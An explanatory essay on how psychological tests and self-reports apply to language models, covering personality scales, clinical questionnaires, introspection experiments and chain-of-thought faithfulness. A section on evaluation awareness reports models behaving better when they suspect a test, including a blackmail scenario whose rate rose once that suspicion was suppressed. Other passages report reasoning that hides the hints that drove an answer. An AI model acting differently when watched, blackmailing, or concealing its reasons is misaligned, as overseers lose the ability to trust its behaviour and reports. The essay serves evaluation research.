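Even a clear test result wouldn't show what caused the bias. ITPro's *Does your AI need a psychologist?* suggests that the models' preference for inaction may come partly from training them to behave as assistants, and adds that describing a machine's behavior with the name of a human bias doesn't show that the machine thinks like a person. A developer who wanted to reduce the bias would need to know its cause, and might look for the wrong one because of the human label.

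### Does the test measure the trait?

Psychologists can't observe extraversion directly, so they infer it from answers to statements such as "I am the life of the party". They trust this inference because of decades of evidence on whether people who agree with one such statement tend to agree with the others, whether their friends describe them the same way, and whether they actually talk more at parties. This kind of evidence supports a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the intended trait.

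Almost all of that evidence is about people. A model has never been to a party, so its answer to a question about parties may come from how people like those in its training text answer, or from developers who trained it to sound friendly. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, early models such as GPT-3 often scored high on narcissism, psychopathy and similar traits, reflecting the unfiltered text they learned from. Modern chatbots consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. If a person changed that much, their friends would notice a different character, but the models may have changed only in how they answer questionnaires.

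Serapio-García and colleagues tried to settle the matter by validating the tests again, on 18 models. They used two questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, that measure the same five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. To get varied answers out of one model, they combined 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes") with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answers, which gives the 1,250 versions. They then checked four things:

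- Reliability: do a model's answers to items about the same trait agree with each other?
- Convergent validity: do the two questionnaires give similar scores for the same trait?
- Discriminant validity: is that agreement clearly stronger than the agreement between different traits, by at least 0.40 on average?
- Criterion validity: do the scores relate to other things as they do in people, so that high agreeableness goes with low aggression?

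Base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, failed badly. For the largest base version of Llama 2, the average correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.00, so its extraversion score on one did not predict its score on the other. The chat version of the same model reached 0.82 but narrowly missed the standard for telling traits apart. GPT-4o reached 0.90 and met that standard. Among models trained to follow instructions, larger ones generally did better than smaller ones.

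These are good results, but the comparison with people can mislead. Scores in a human study vary because different people took the test, whereas these vary because one model received 1,250 different prompts. The correlations show that GPT-4o presents much the same character in both questionnaires when given a particular biography and form of question, but not that it has a character of its own that stays the same whatever the prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues call the personality they measured "synthetic", and Hagendorff and colleagues advise treating such scores as a property of a model with a particular prompt.

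The check on aggression also used a questionnaire, so a model could pass it however it behaved, just by having learned that people who call themselves cooperative also deny hitting anyone. Serapio-García seems well aware of this, and says in St John's College, Cambridge's *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still act aggressively in real tasks when given the same prompts.

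Evidence is mixed on whether models' personality traits show up in their behaviour. When Serapio-García and colleagues told models to be more or less extraverted, agreeable or high in other traits, the models' social media posts changed to match. Hedrih (2026), in *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, describes a study of three models in which agreeableness made them more cooperative and the other traits mattered little. In a study reported in Science News' *Are AI chatbot 'personalities' in the eye of the beholder?*, researchers created 500 chatbots with distinct personalities, checked them with standard tests and had 500 people talk to them. Agreeableness was the only trait on which the chatbot's score and the user's impression matched more often than not. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a mismatch between how models describe themselves and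 how they behave.

People also describe themselves imperfectly, but psychologists know roughly how accurate these self-descriptions are for different traits and groups. Until similar evidence exists for models, personality questionnaires work better on people, even though they are far easier to give to models. A model's abilities also don't necessarily follow the human pattern. In a comparison with 1,907 people, reported by ITPro, GPT-4 understood false beliefs and indirect requests at least as well as the people did, but struggled to recognise a social faux pas. An examiner who saw only the first two results could easily have overestimated the model.

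### Seven models and seventy sets of answers

Running a test many times can make a study look larger than it is. Psychologists at the University of Mainz gave personality questionnaires to 70 people and seven chatbots, including two versions of ChatGPT, and asked them all to describe themselves in German. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) reports that the chatbots appeared more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the people. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, the researchers ran each model ten times, so the seven chatbots produced as many sets of answers as the 70 people.

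The two groups are not the same size in the sense that matters. Seventy people tested once are 70 subjects. Seven models tested ten times are seven subjects, and the extra runs mostly repeat what the first run revealed. Statisticians estimate how much information repeated measurements contain with the formula

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where N is the total number of answer sets, m is the number from each subject, and ρ is the correlation between answer sets from the same subject. If ρ is 0, every run is as informative as a new subject, and the effective number is 70. If ρ is 1, each run is a perfect copy, and it is 7. Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟* reports a correlation of 0.88 between answers given a day apart. That isn't quite the quantity the formula needs, but as a rough guide it gives 70 / (1 + 9 × 0.88), or about 8. A million runs of each model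 would also give about 8.

The seven models may amount to fewer than seven independent cases, because Gemini and Gemma both come from Google, two others are versions of ChatGPT, and all seven probably learned from much the same text. The study is therefore good evidence of how these models described themselves, but it is fairly weak support for claims about chatbots in general. Another part of the study shows how much the choice of models can matter. Ten people and six models tried to tell which self-descriptions came from machines, and the people were right 83 per cent of the time and the models 67 per cent. But Mediafax notes that Gemma and Gemini did about as well as the average person, so the gap might have almost vanished with a few more models like those two.

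Running a test many times is still useful for learning how one model behaves. A company that wants to use GPT-4o doesn't need to test a sample of chatbots, because it only cares about GPT-4o, and every copy is the same. It can measure GPT-4o's behavior as precisely as it likes by repeating the test.

But a precise measurement can still be of something trivial. Chinese researchers gave five chatbots a 60-item personality questionnaire 30 times per language. Digital Trends' *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages* reports that ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 out of 5 for open-mindedness in English and 4.81 in Mandarin. With enough runs, almost any such difference will be statistically significant, and a difference of 0.07 could easily come from the translation. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of language from the effect of the translated statements'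 wording.

### Asking indirectly

In early 2023 Mahzarin Banaji, the Harvard psychologist who helped coin the term "implicit bias", had a student ask ChatGPT what its implicit biases were. It answered, "I am a white male." A month later she asked again, and it said that as a machine it had no biases except any it had picked up from its training data (Association for Psychological Science, *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*). Banaji thinks the model still had the same biases but had learned to cover them up, as a child learns to give a polite answer.

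Two answers can't prove that, because a model may answer differently each time, and its developers may have changed more than how it presents itself. But her worry is reasonable, and psychologists, who have the same worry about people, usually avoid asking directly. Banaji and her colleagues asked GPT, Gemini and Claude to pair a list of pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of two models. Each model overwhelmingly paired words like "peace" and "love" with its own name, its maker or its maker's chief executive, and words like "war" and "hate" with a competitor.

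The preference disappeared when the team used the interface for software developers instead of the public website. They traced this to a line, present only in the web version, that told the model which model it was. When they added the line, the preference came back. When they told a model that it was a different model, it preferred the one it had been told it was.

This elegant experiment couldn't be done with people, because they can't be convinced that they are someone else. It shows that information about identity caused the preference. It's less clear whether the preference should be called "self-love", as the researchers call it. Perhaps the model associates pleasant words with any name that a prompt presents as a helpful assistant. A useful control would describe a rival just as warmly without telling the model being tested that it is that rival. Banaji and her colleagues stress that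 their result doesn't indicate humanlike sentience. They have submitted the work for publication and presented it as a poster in February 2026, so other researchers have had little chance to check it.

### Models on the couch

Clinical questionnaires raise the same difficulties more dramatically. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients. A researcher playing the therapist first asked the models open questions about their early years, relationships, failures and hopes, and assured them they would be safe and heard. The models then filled in standard questionnaires for anxiety, depression, shame and other problems, still in the role of client.

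The stories described training on text as a chaotic childhood, later training as punishment, and safety testing as betrayal. Gemini said it had "learned to fear the loss function", the measure of error that guides training. Claude repeatedly declined the role, although a psychiatrist has held sessions with a version of it.

The scores depended heavily on how the researchers presented the questions. The GAD-7 is a seven-question anxiety screening test with a maximum score of 21. ChatGPT in its extended thinking mode scored 12 when asked one question at a time, which would count as moderate anxiety in a person. It scored 0 when given the whole questionnaire at once. On a questionnaire about worry, it went from 80, the highest possible score, to 16, the lowest. ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a questionnaire when they were given all of it and then gave healthy answers, which Khadangi and colleagues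 connect with the change in scores. Gemini 3.0 Pro often recognised the questionnaires too, but its anxiety score rose from 15 to 19 with the whole questionnaire.

A later experiment suggests that recognising the test is only part of the explanation. In 100 sessions, the researchers asked the GAD-7 questions one by one but varied the interviewer's manner. The models' average score was 13.1 with a warm interviewer, 14.0 with one who reframed their answers as a cognitive therapist might, 0.04 with a neutral one, and 0 with one who declined to engage emotionally. When asked at the end of each session, the models always named the GAD-7, so models that can identify the test can still score very differently on it, though they may not have recognised it while answering.

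A model's score in the "severe" range doesn't amount to a diagnosis, because the cut-offs come from studies of people, in whom a high score makes an anxiety disorder more likely. Nobody has shown that a high score makes anything similar more likely in a model. Even in people, the GAD-7 is a screening test, and a clinician still has to ask how long the symptoms have lasted and how they affect the patient's life. The researchers also had to adapt questions that assumed a body, a family or a calendar. If a patient scored 14 with a friendly interviewer and 0 with a neutral one, most clinicians would doubt the score before making a diagnosis. Khadangi and colleagues agree that the ranges have no diagnostic meaning for models.

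The researchers do claim that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", a tendency to return to training, evaluation and constraint. These themes were as common in the first answers of fresh conversations as in the first answers of continuous ones, and they persisted when the researchers contradicted them directly and when they banned technical terms. This is decent evidence that the themes don't depend on a long emotional conversation. But a chatbot that has to talk about its past has little to talk about except training. When the researchers told the models to refer to themselves as "the model" and avoid emotional language, training still came up in 60 per cent of the 175 answers, but shame no longer appeared in any. The stable themes may therefore be fairly ordinary, and the disturbing emotional content seems to depend on the user inviting it. It could still harm a lonely or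 distressed user who invites it by accident.

### When the subject suspects a test

People also give healthier answers when they know what a test is for. Someone taking a personality test for a job application is unlikely to agree that they are lazy. Psychologists call this socially desirable answering. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI’s social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* describes the same tendency in GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2, and reports that newer and larger models showed it more strongly.

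People may also change their behaviour simply because someone is studying them. This is called the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where workers in the 1920s supposedly produced more whenever researchers made the lighting brighter or dimmer. The economists Steven Levitt and John List later recovered the original data and found that this pattern wasn't there, though they saw some subtler hints of an effect. Psychologists have worried about the effect for decades, but its size probably varies a great deal from one study to another.

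The equivalent in models is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. It can increase during training, and in one experimental run at OpenAI the rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives rates of 8 to 17 per cent, depending on the test. Anthropic measured these with a probe on the model's activations, so they can include suspicions that the model never wrote down. They also depend on how good the probe is, and comparing them directly with OpenAI's figures would be unwise.

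Researchers could miss all of a model's misbehaviour even if it suspects a test in only 17 per cent of scenarios. Suppose the model would misbehave in 2 per cent of real cases but always behaves well when it suspects a test. If its suspicions are random, researchers will see misbehaviour in 0.83 × 2, or about 1.7 per cent of scenarios, which is close to the truth. But the suspicions are unlikely to be random, because a tempting scenario, like the one in which Claude found emails about an affair, also looks like something a researcher made up. If the model suspects a test in every scenario where it would otherwise misbehave, researchers will see no misbehaviour.

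Researchers can find the pattern of activations that represents the suspicion, suppress it and run the same scenario again, which psychologists can't do with people. In an experiment with a blackmail scenario, suppressing the idea that the situation was fake raised the rate of blackmail from 0 to 7 per cent. The original score of zero would have been falsely reassuring, since the model's good behaviour depended at least partly on a suspicion that might be absent in real use.

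Astral Codex Ten reports a milder result for Mythos. Suppressing evaluation awareness made the model somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The model may behave much the same whether or not it suspects a test, or the suppression may have removed only a little of the suspicion. Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody knows whether it removed 1 per cent of the suspicion or all of it, and that Anthropic didn't report whether the suppression made the model less capable in other ways.

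The 7 per cent figure needs similar caution, because suppressing a pattern may remove more than one belief, just as blocking Mythos's features for security risks seems to have removed some of its restraint. Suppressing the idea "this is fake" might also remove a more general wariness about strange situations, and without that wariness a model might behave worse even in cases it would have known to be real. Researchers can test for this by suppressing unrelated patterns to the same degree to see whether blackmail also rises, and by checking that the model still handles ordinary tasks normally. Even if the result passes these checks, 7 per cent is the rate for an altered model in one invented scenario, and the rate in actual offices could be higher or lower.

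Psychologists can sometimes avoid arousing a volunteer's suspicion, though they can't switch it off. Employers who receive made-up job applications, for example, don't know they are in an experiment, so they decide as they normally would. Developers can get closer to this by building tests from real conversations and office files, and Anthropic responded to Mythos's suspicions partly by making its tests less obvious. This works best for common behaviour, such as flattery or bad medical advice, because developers have plenty of real examples to copy. It is much harder for blackmail or sabotage, because almost nobody has seen a model do these things outside a test or knows what a realistic case would look like.

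## Whose account of itself is more reliable?

In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 customers which pair was the best quality. Customers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

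Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes many experiments like this. In one, students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, "ocean–moon" might make someone think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the share of students who gave the intended answers, from 10 to 20 per cent, but students hardly ever mentioned them. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. (About half of them would presumably have named it anyway, so for them this may have been the real reason.)

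Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their behaviour usually infer a plausible cause, as an outsider would. In one experiment, people rated a job applicant and then estimated how much her looks, or a cup of coffee she had spilled, had affected their ratings. For most ratings, the estimates bore little relation to the real effects. They closely matched the guesses of people who had only heard which facts were involved.

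People will even explain choices they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two faces in each of 15 pairs of photographs. In three rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of cases, or about 26 per cent including those who later said they had suspected something. Some who didn't notice praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

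People can invent explanations for their own actions and sincerely believe them, which psychologists call confabulation. One example comes from a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed him a chicken's foot, which only his left hemisphere could see, and a snowy scene, which only his right could see. When he picked related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, hadn't seen the snow, but he explained without hesitation that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

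Nisbett and Wilson still accepted that people know what they are paying attention to, what they feel and what they plan to do. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report their current thoughts fairly well while solving a problem, but are much worse at explaining afterwards why they did something. The stocking question was also unfair in one respect, because each customer saw one arrangement and chose once, and so couldn't have known that customers in general favoured the right.

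### Why a model's self-description is weak evidence

A child who learns the word "pain" has already felt pain, but a language model learns the word from people's descriptions, so it can describe pain convincingly whether or not it has any similar state. Lindsey (2026) says in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that this training gives models "a playbook" for acting as if they could introspect. Developers then train a model to describe itself in particular ways, which may include denying that it has thoughts or feelings, so its denials are weak evidence too.

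A self-description can be true without involving introspection. A model may call itself a "transformer-based language model" because developers trained it to, just as people may know their blood group from a card in their wallet. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, therefore sets four conditions for a report to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the internal state changes. The state must affect the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written, since a model that has just written three sentences about the sea could infer its topic from them. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it. Otherwise, extra activation for "love" might only make "love" the most likely word to complete "I am thinking about".

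### Planting a thought

To test this, Lindsey planted thoughts in several versions of Claude. For each of 50 words, he made a pattern of activations, much as researchers make emotion vectors. He then added the pattern to the model's activations during a conversation in which he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. The model succeeded only if it said it noticed a thought before naming the right concept. If it named the concept first, it could have inferred from its own text that a thought had been injected.

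Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, at the best layer and strength. The commercially released models never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Their true rate of false alarms is probably below 3 per cent, because at that rate the chance of seeing none in 100 trials would be only about 5 per cent (0.97¹⁰⁰). A "yes" from such a model is therefore good evidence of an injection, but a "no" is only weak evidence against one. If researchers inject a thought in half of the trials and the model notices only 20 per cent of them, about 44 per cent of its "no" answers will be wrong.

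Injections might also make models say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by asking unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no, and the injections didn't produce more yeses. But the result depended on telling the model what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 answers suggested introspection.

Lindsey also ran a test that resembles choice blindness. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation, as if the model had written it. When asked about it, Opus 4.1 said the word was an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the activations from just before the word, the model accepted "bread" as intentional. The model seems to have checked its earlier activations to decide whether it had meant the word. It was harder to fool than most of the people with the photographs,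 though an out-of-place "bread" is more conspicuous than a swapped face.

Other researchers have repeated the main experiment on models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts with large Qwen and Llama models, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 with Gemma3-27B.

| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
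|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | at least 20% | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 in 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 in 50 trials |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different layers, strengths and scoring methods. The figures for Qwen and Llama also leave out garbled answers. The last two rows show how much a model's training can hide. Removing the pattern of activations that makes Gemma refuse requests led it to report almost six times as many injections, though it also raised some false alarms. Gemma had apparently been registering many injections that it denied.

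### Noticing that something is odd

A model may detect an injected thought without being able to identify it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. It also gives "apple" a probability of 97 per cent when simply asked to name a word. Lederman and Mahowald think the model detects that something is wrong and then makes up the content, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants made up reasons. Even a correct answer is weak evidence that the model identified the thought, because adding the pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" on any subject.

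Lederman and Mahowald also asked control questions. At one layer and injection strength where the main effect looked convincing, Qwen said it felt as if it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 per cent. It reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so they still think the effect is real at such settings. But at many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had been injected as to say that it had been.

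Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may only be detecting something unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often described this as an injected thought. Even when "the text was manipulated" was one of the possible answers, they couldn't distinguish these trials from those with altered activations.

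This is a serious problem for the claim that models detect tampering with their activations, but a smaller one for the claim that they can sense their own states. Someone who feels dizzy may not know whether the cause is a drug or a lack of sleep, but they are still right that they feel dizzy. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. Their deeper objection is that passing the test doesn't require monitoring. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations were unusually large could pass without introspecting.

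Settling this requires looking at how a model produces the answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the answer in Gemma to two groups of features. One group pushes the model towards "no" by default. The other responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses the first, which allows a "yes". This is more complicated than a simple push towards "yes", but the mechanism may still only detect unusual activity. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) interprets its evidence more generously, as a sign that models process information about their internal state and regulate how they report it.

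Some versions of the test may also be too easy. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The finished base model of OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6 per cent of the time at the best setting, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. But even before training, when the weights were random, a probe on the activations found the sentence 37.2 per cent of the time. The disturbance is evidently easy to detect, so a model that reports it may still be unable to report how it reasons.

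Other models fail to report changes to their own processing even though the information is there. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered parts of eight models while they worked on ordinary test questions and asked them whether anything had changed. In randomly chosen pairs of one altered and one normal run, the model's answer pointed more strongly to a change in the altered run 50.07 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. For two of the models, Ferrara trained probes, which distinguished altered runs from normal ones with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy. The eight models had at most 15 billion weights and the successful ones in the table are larger, so size may explain some of the difference.

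*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar failure with a more important state. The researchers gave a model a "pain" state that changed its behaviour and that they could still read from the activations where the answer formed. The model reported the state no more often than in matched control runs in all but one comparison, where the difference was 2.2 percentage points. But the model could learn to name the state without error, so a model's silence about such a state isn't good evidence that the state is absent. The experiment also doesn't show that the state involves any feeling.

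### Who predicts a model best?

Self-knowledge should also help a model predict what it will do. But an outsider may be able to make the same prediction from the model's past behaviour, as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders did with people. To show self-knowledge, the model therefore has to predict its own behaviour better than a well-informed outsider can. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access.

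In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own answers in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour to predict the same answers. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second did. Without such training, most models' predictions didn't fit their own behaviour notably better than another model's. Only GPT-4o beat guessing the most common answer, and it barely did so. The training may have taught the first model to answer the hypothetical question as if it were real and report the result. That would give it an advantage over outsiders, but wouldn't require it to represent its own states.

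*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about their own tendencies with what they did. When models had only an abstract description of the behaviour, the correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.19 when they saw records of their own past behaviour, and to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, which still accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, predicted the models' behaviour better than the models themselves did, at 0.28. Models did no better with their own records than with another model's.

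*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanation of an answer helps predict its other answers more than an explanation from a model in a different family does, even if that model is stronger. Some models may have had an advantage because they had access to their own reasoning. The Gemma 3 models had no such reasoning to draw on, but their explanations helped too.

These results are compatible. *Strangers to Themselves* asked about general tendencies, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used explanations of particular answers. A model that misreads a question may misread it again when explaining its answer, so the explanation would help predict its next mistake even if the model did not introspect. A pupil's explanation of a mistake about decimals helps a teacher in the same way.

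### A hint in the question

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers often read it to find out why a model did something. To check whether it gives the real cause, researchers use a method much like Nisbett and Wilson's. They add something that should influence the answer, check that it does, and see whether the explanation mentions it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that also uses position. The correct answer to every example in the prompt came first, and models began to favour the first option.

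*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint might be, for example, a Stanford professor's opinion or an answer key obtained without permission. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. In each case, another model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

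On average, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9 per cent, and an answer they had supposedly given in an earlier conversation only 35.5 per cent. Model size made little difference.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Another method, which started by searching for telltale phrases, gave a rate of 97.3 per cent for the professor. Presumably many models mentioned the professor and then wrote as if they had reached the answer independently. Many users read only the final answer, which is much less informative than the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 55.4 per cent of influenced responses mentioned the hint in the reasoning but not in the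 answer, and 11.8 per cent mentioned it in neither.

Young's hints were explicit statements in the question, while nobody told the customers that position mattered. The results therefore don't show that models explain themselves better than the customers did. A fairer comparison would give people the same exam questions with the same professor's opinion and ask them to write down their reasoning.

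Nisbett and Wilson couldn't tell which students would have said "Tide" anyway, whereas Young could run each question with and without the hint, just as the same job application can be tested under two names. But one run of each isn't quite enough, because models are so sensitive to wording. Suppose a model would change 9 per cent of its answers after any irrelevant addition. With four options, about a third of those changes, or 3 per cent of all answers, would land on the hinted one. If the model switches to the hinted answer 20 per cent of the time, about 15 per cent of those switches have nothing to do with the hint, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint would be accurate. Repeating each question with irrelevant additions in place of the hint would show how often this happens.

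An explanation that leaves out the hint isn't necessarily false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives examples in which the hint changed the reasoning itself, for example by making the model skip options it would otherwise have considered. The written steps may then have led to the answer, even though they don't explain why the model took them. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. Researchers can test this by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and seeing how the likely answers change. People can't restart a train of thought this way, and would probably find it hard to notice such a bias in themselves.

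### Checking the report

Researchers can create a particular state inside a model and check whether the model reports it correctly, which they can't do with a person's brain. They can also use such interventions to improve the reports. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report low-level signals, such as the activation of a unit. A model can learn to guess these signals from the text, so the researchers altered them during training. This made the reports depend more on the signals themselves.

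Checking a model's report about a reason is much harder than checking one about a signal. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined mistakes that models made on ordinary requests. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They also asked an AI agent to predict whether such changes would alter a model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and a third tool for reading activations didn't improve its predictions. The tools usually identified the concept and the behaviour but rarely indicated that one caused the other. For now, the best way to check a model's stated reason is often to change the prompt and run the model again.

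The main way to check what people say about themselves is to compare it with their behaviour. An optician who asks which line of letters looks clear can also ask the patient to read it. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people's confidence matches whether they are right, separately from how good they are at the task. They have also found where self-reports go wrong. For example, people often judge how well they will remember something by how familiar it feels.

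That record carries over from one person to the next much better than from one model to the next. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested successive versions of OLMo-3.1-32B and found that the early ones often reported an injected thought when there was none. After one more stage of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, these false reports fell to almost zero.

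## Are people easier to predict because we are people ourselves?

When a friend misses the last train home, we know roughly how she feels without having to measure anything. People get tired and feel pain in much the same ways, were all children once, and share most of their emotions. So we can try to predict what another person will do by imagining ourselves in their situation and noticing what we would want to do. If this works well, people may be easier to predict than language models, even though researchers have much better access to the models.

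### How everyday prediction might work

Folk psychology is philosophers' name for the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs, desires and feelings. Philosophers disagree about how it works. On the simulation account, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed independently in 1986, people use their own minds as a model of someone else's. They pretend to have the other person's beliefs and desires, let their own decision-making run without acting on the result, and expect the other person to decide the same way.

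Alvin Goldman, who developed this account, used an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a taxi to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after both flights were due to leave. Crane's flight left on time, but Tees's was delayed and left just five minutes before they arrived. When Kahneman and Tversky asked who was more upset, 96 per cent of people said Tees. Goldman doubted that so many people know a psychological law about near misses. It seems more likely that they imagined both cases and found Tees's worse.

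The rival account holds that folk psychology is a theory, made up of many rules about minds that people know but mostly couldn't state. One such rule is that someone who wants a thing and knows how to get it will usually try. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols defended this view by pointing to mistakes people make when predicting others. The customers who favoured the stockings on the far right had ordinary minds, so anyone who simulated them should have predicted the preference, yet it surprises almost everybody. People would be surprised if they were relying on a theory that lacked a rule about position. Defenders of simulation reply that imagining four pairs of stockings is different from looking at them, so the simulation starts from the wrong input.

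Other mistakes are easier to explain by simulation. Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym whether hikers lost without food or water would suffer more from thirst or from hunger. People who had just exercised were more likely to say thirst than people about to exercise. If they were only applying a theory about hikers, their own thirst shouldn't have affected their answers. Most researchers now think that people use both simulation and theory. The balance matters for understanding AI because simulation should fail on a system whose mind works differently, while people can revise a theory to fit it.

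Daniel Dennett described a way of predicting a system that doesn't depend on being similar to it. Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its moves from the electricity in its circuits or from the design of its program. It is much quicker to assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will make a good move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. It means working out what a system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act sensibly as a result.

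Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". No line of the program contained that thought, but the description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Treating a program as if it had beliefs and goals, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, works least well for mistakes, because it predicts what a sensible agent would do. To predict a blunder, the opponent needs to know something about how this particular player goes wrong.

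### Liars, strangers and spouses

Everyone has told lies, so detecting them should be a good test of how much it helps to be human. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 24,483 people who tried to distinguish strangers' lies from truths. Usually, half of the statements were true, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. People averaged 54 per cent, recognising 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies.

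There is little sign that some people are much better at detecting lies than others. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best individual scores, around 75 per cent, were no higher than guessing would have produced among so many people, and that experienced judges did no better than novices. People also can't tell when they are right. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, found a correlation of 0.04 between confidence and accuracy across 18 samples.

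The average also depends on how many lies there are. Suppose only 10 of 100 statements are lies. At Bond and DePaulo's rates, a judge would catch about five of them and wrongly suspect 35 of the 90 truths, so only about 12 per cent of the judge's suspicions would be right. Someone who believed everything would be right 90 per cent of the time. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind. If most of what people hear is true, trusting others is a sensible habit, though it makes them less accurate in an experiment where half of the statements are false.

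These experiments are unusually hard tests of how well people read each other, so they don't show that people are generally bad at it. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the liar and the judge already knew each other, and those in which judges had training or technical aids. Liars also try to mislead the judge. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compared two explanations, that people look for the wrong signs and that liars give few reliable signs, and concluded that the second matters more, which would limit how much being human helps a judge detect lies.

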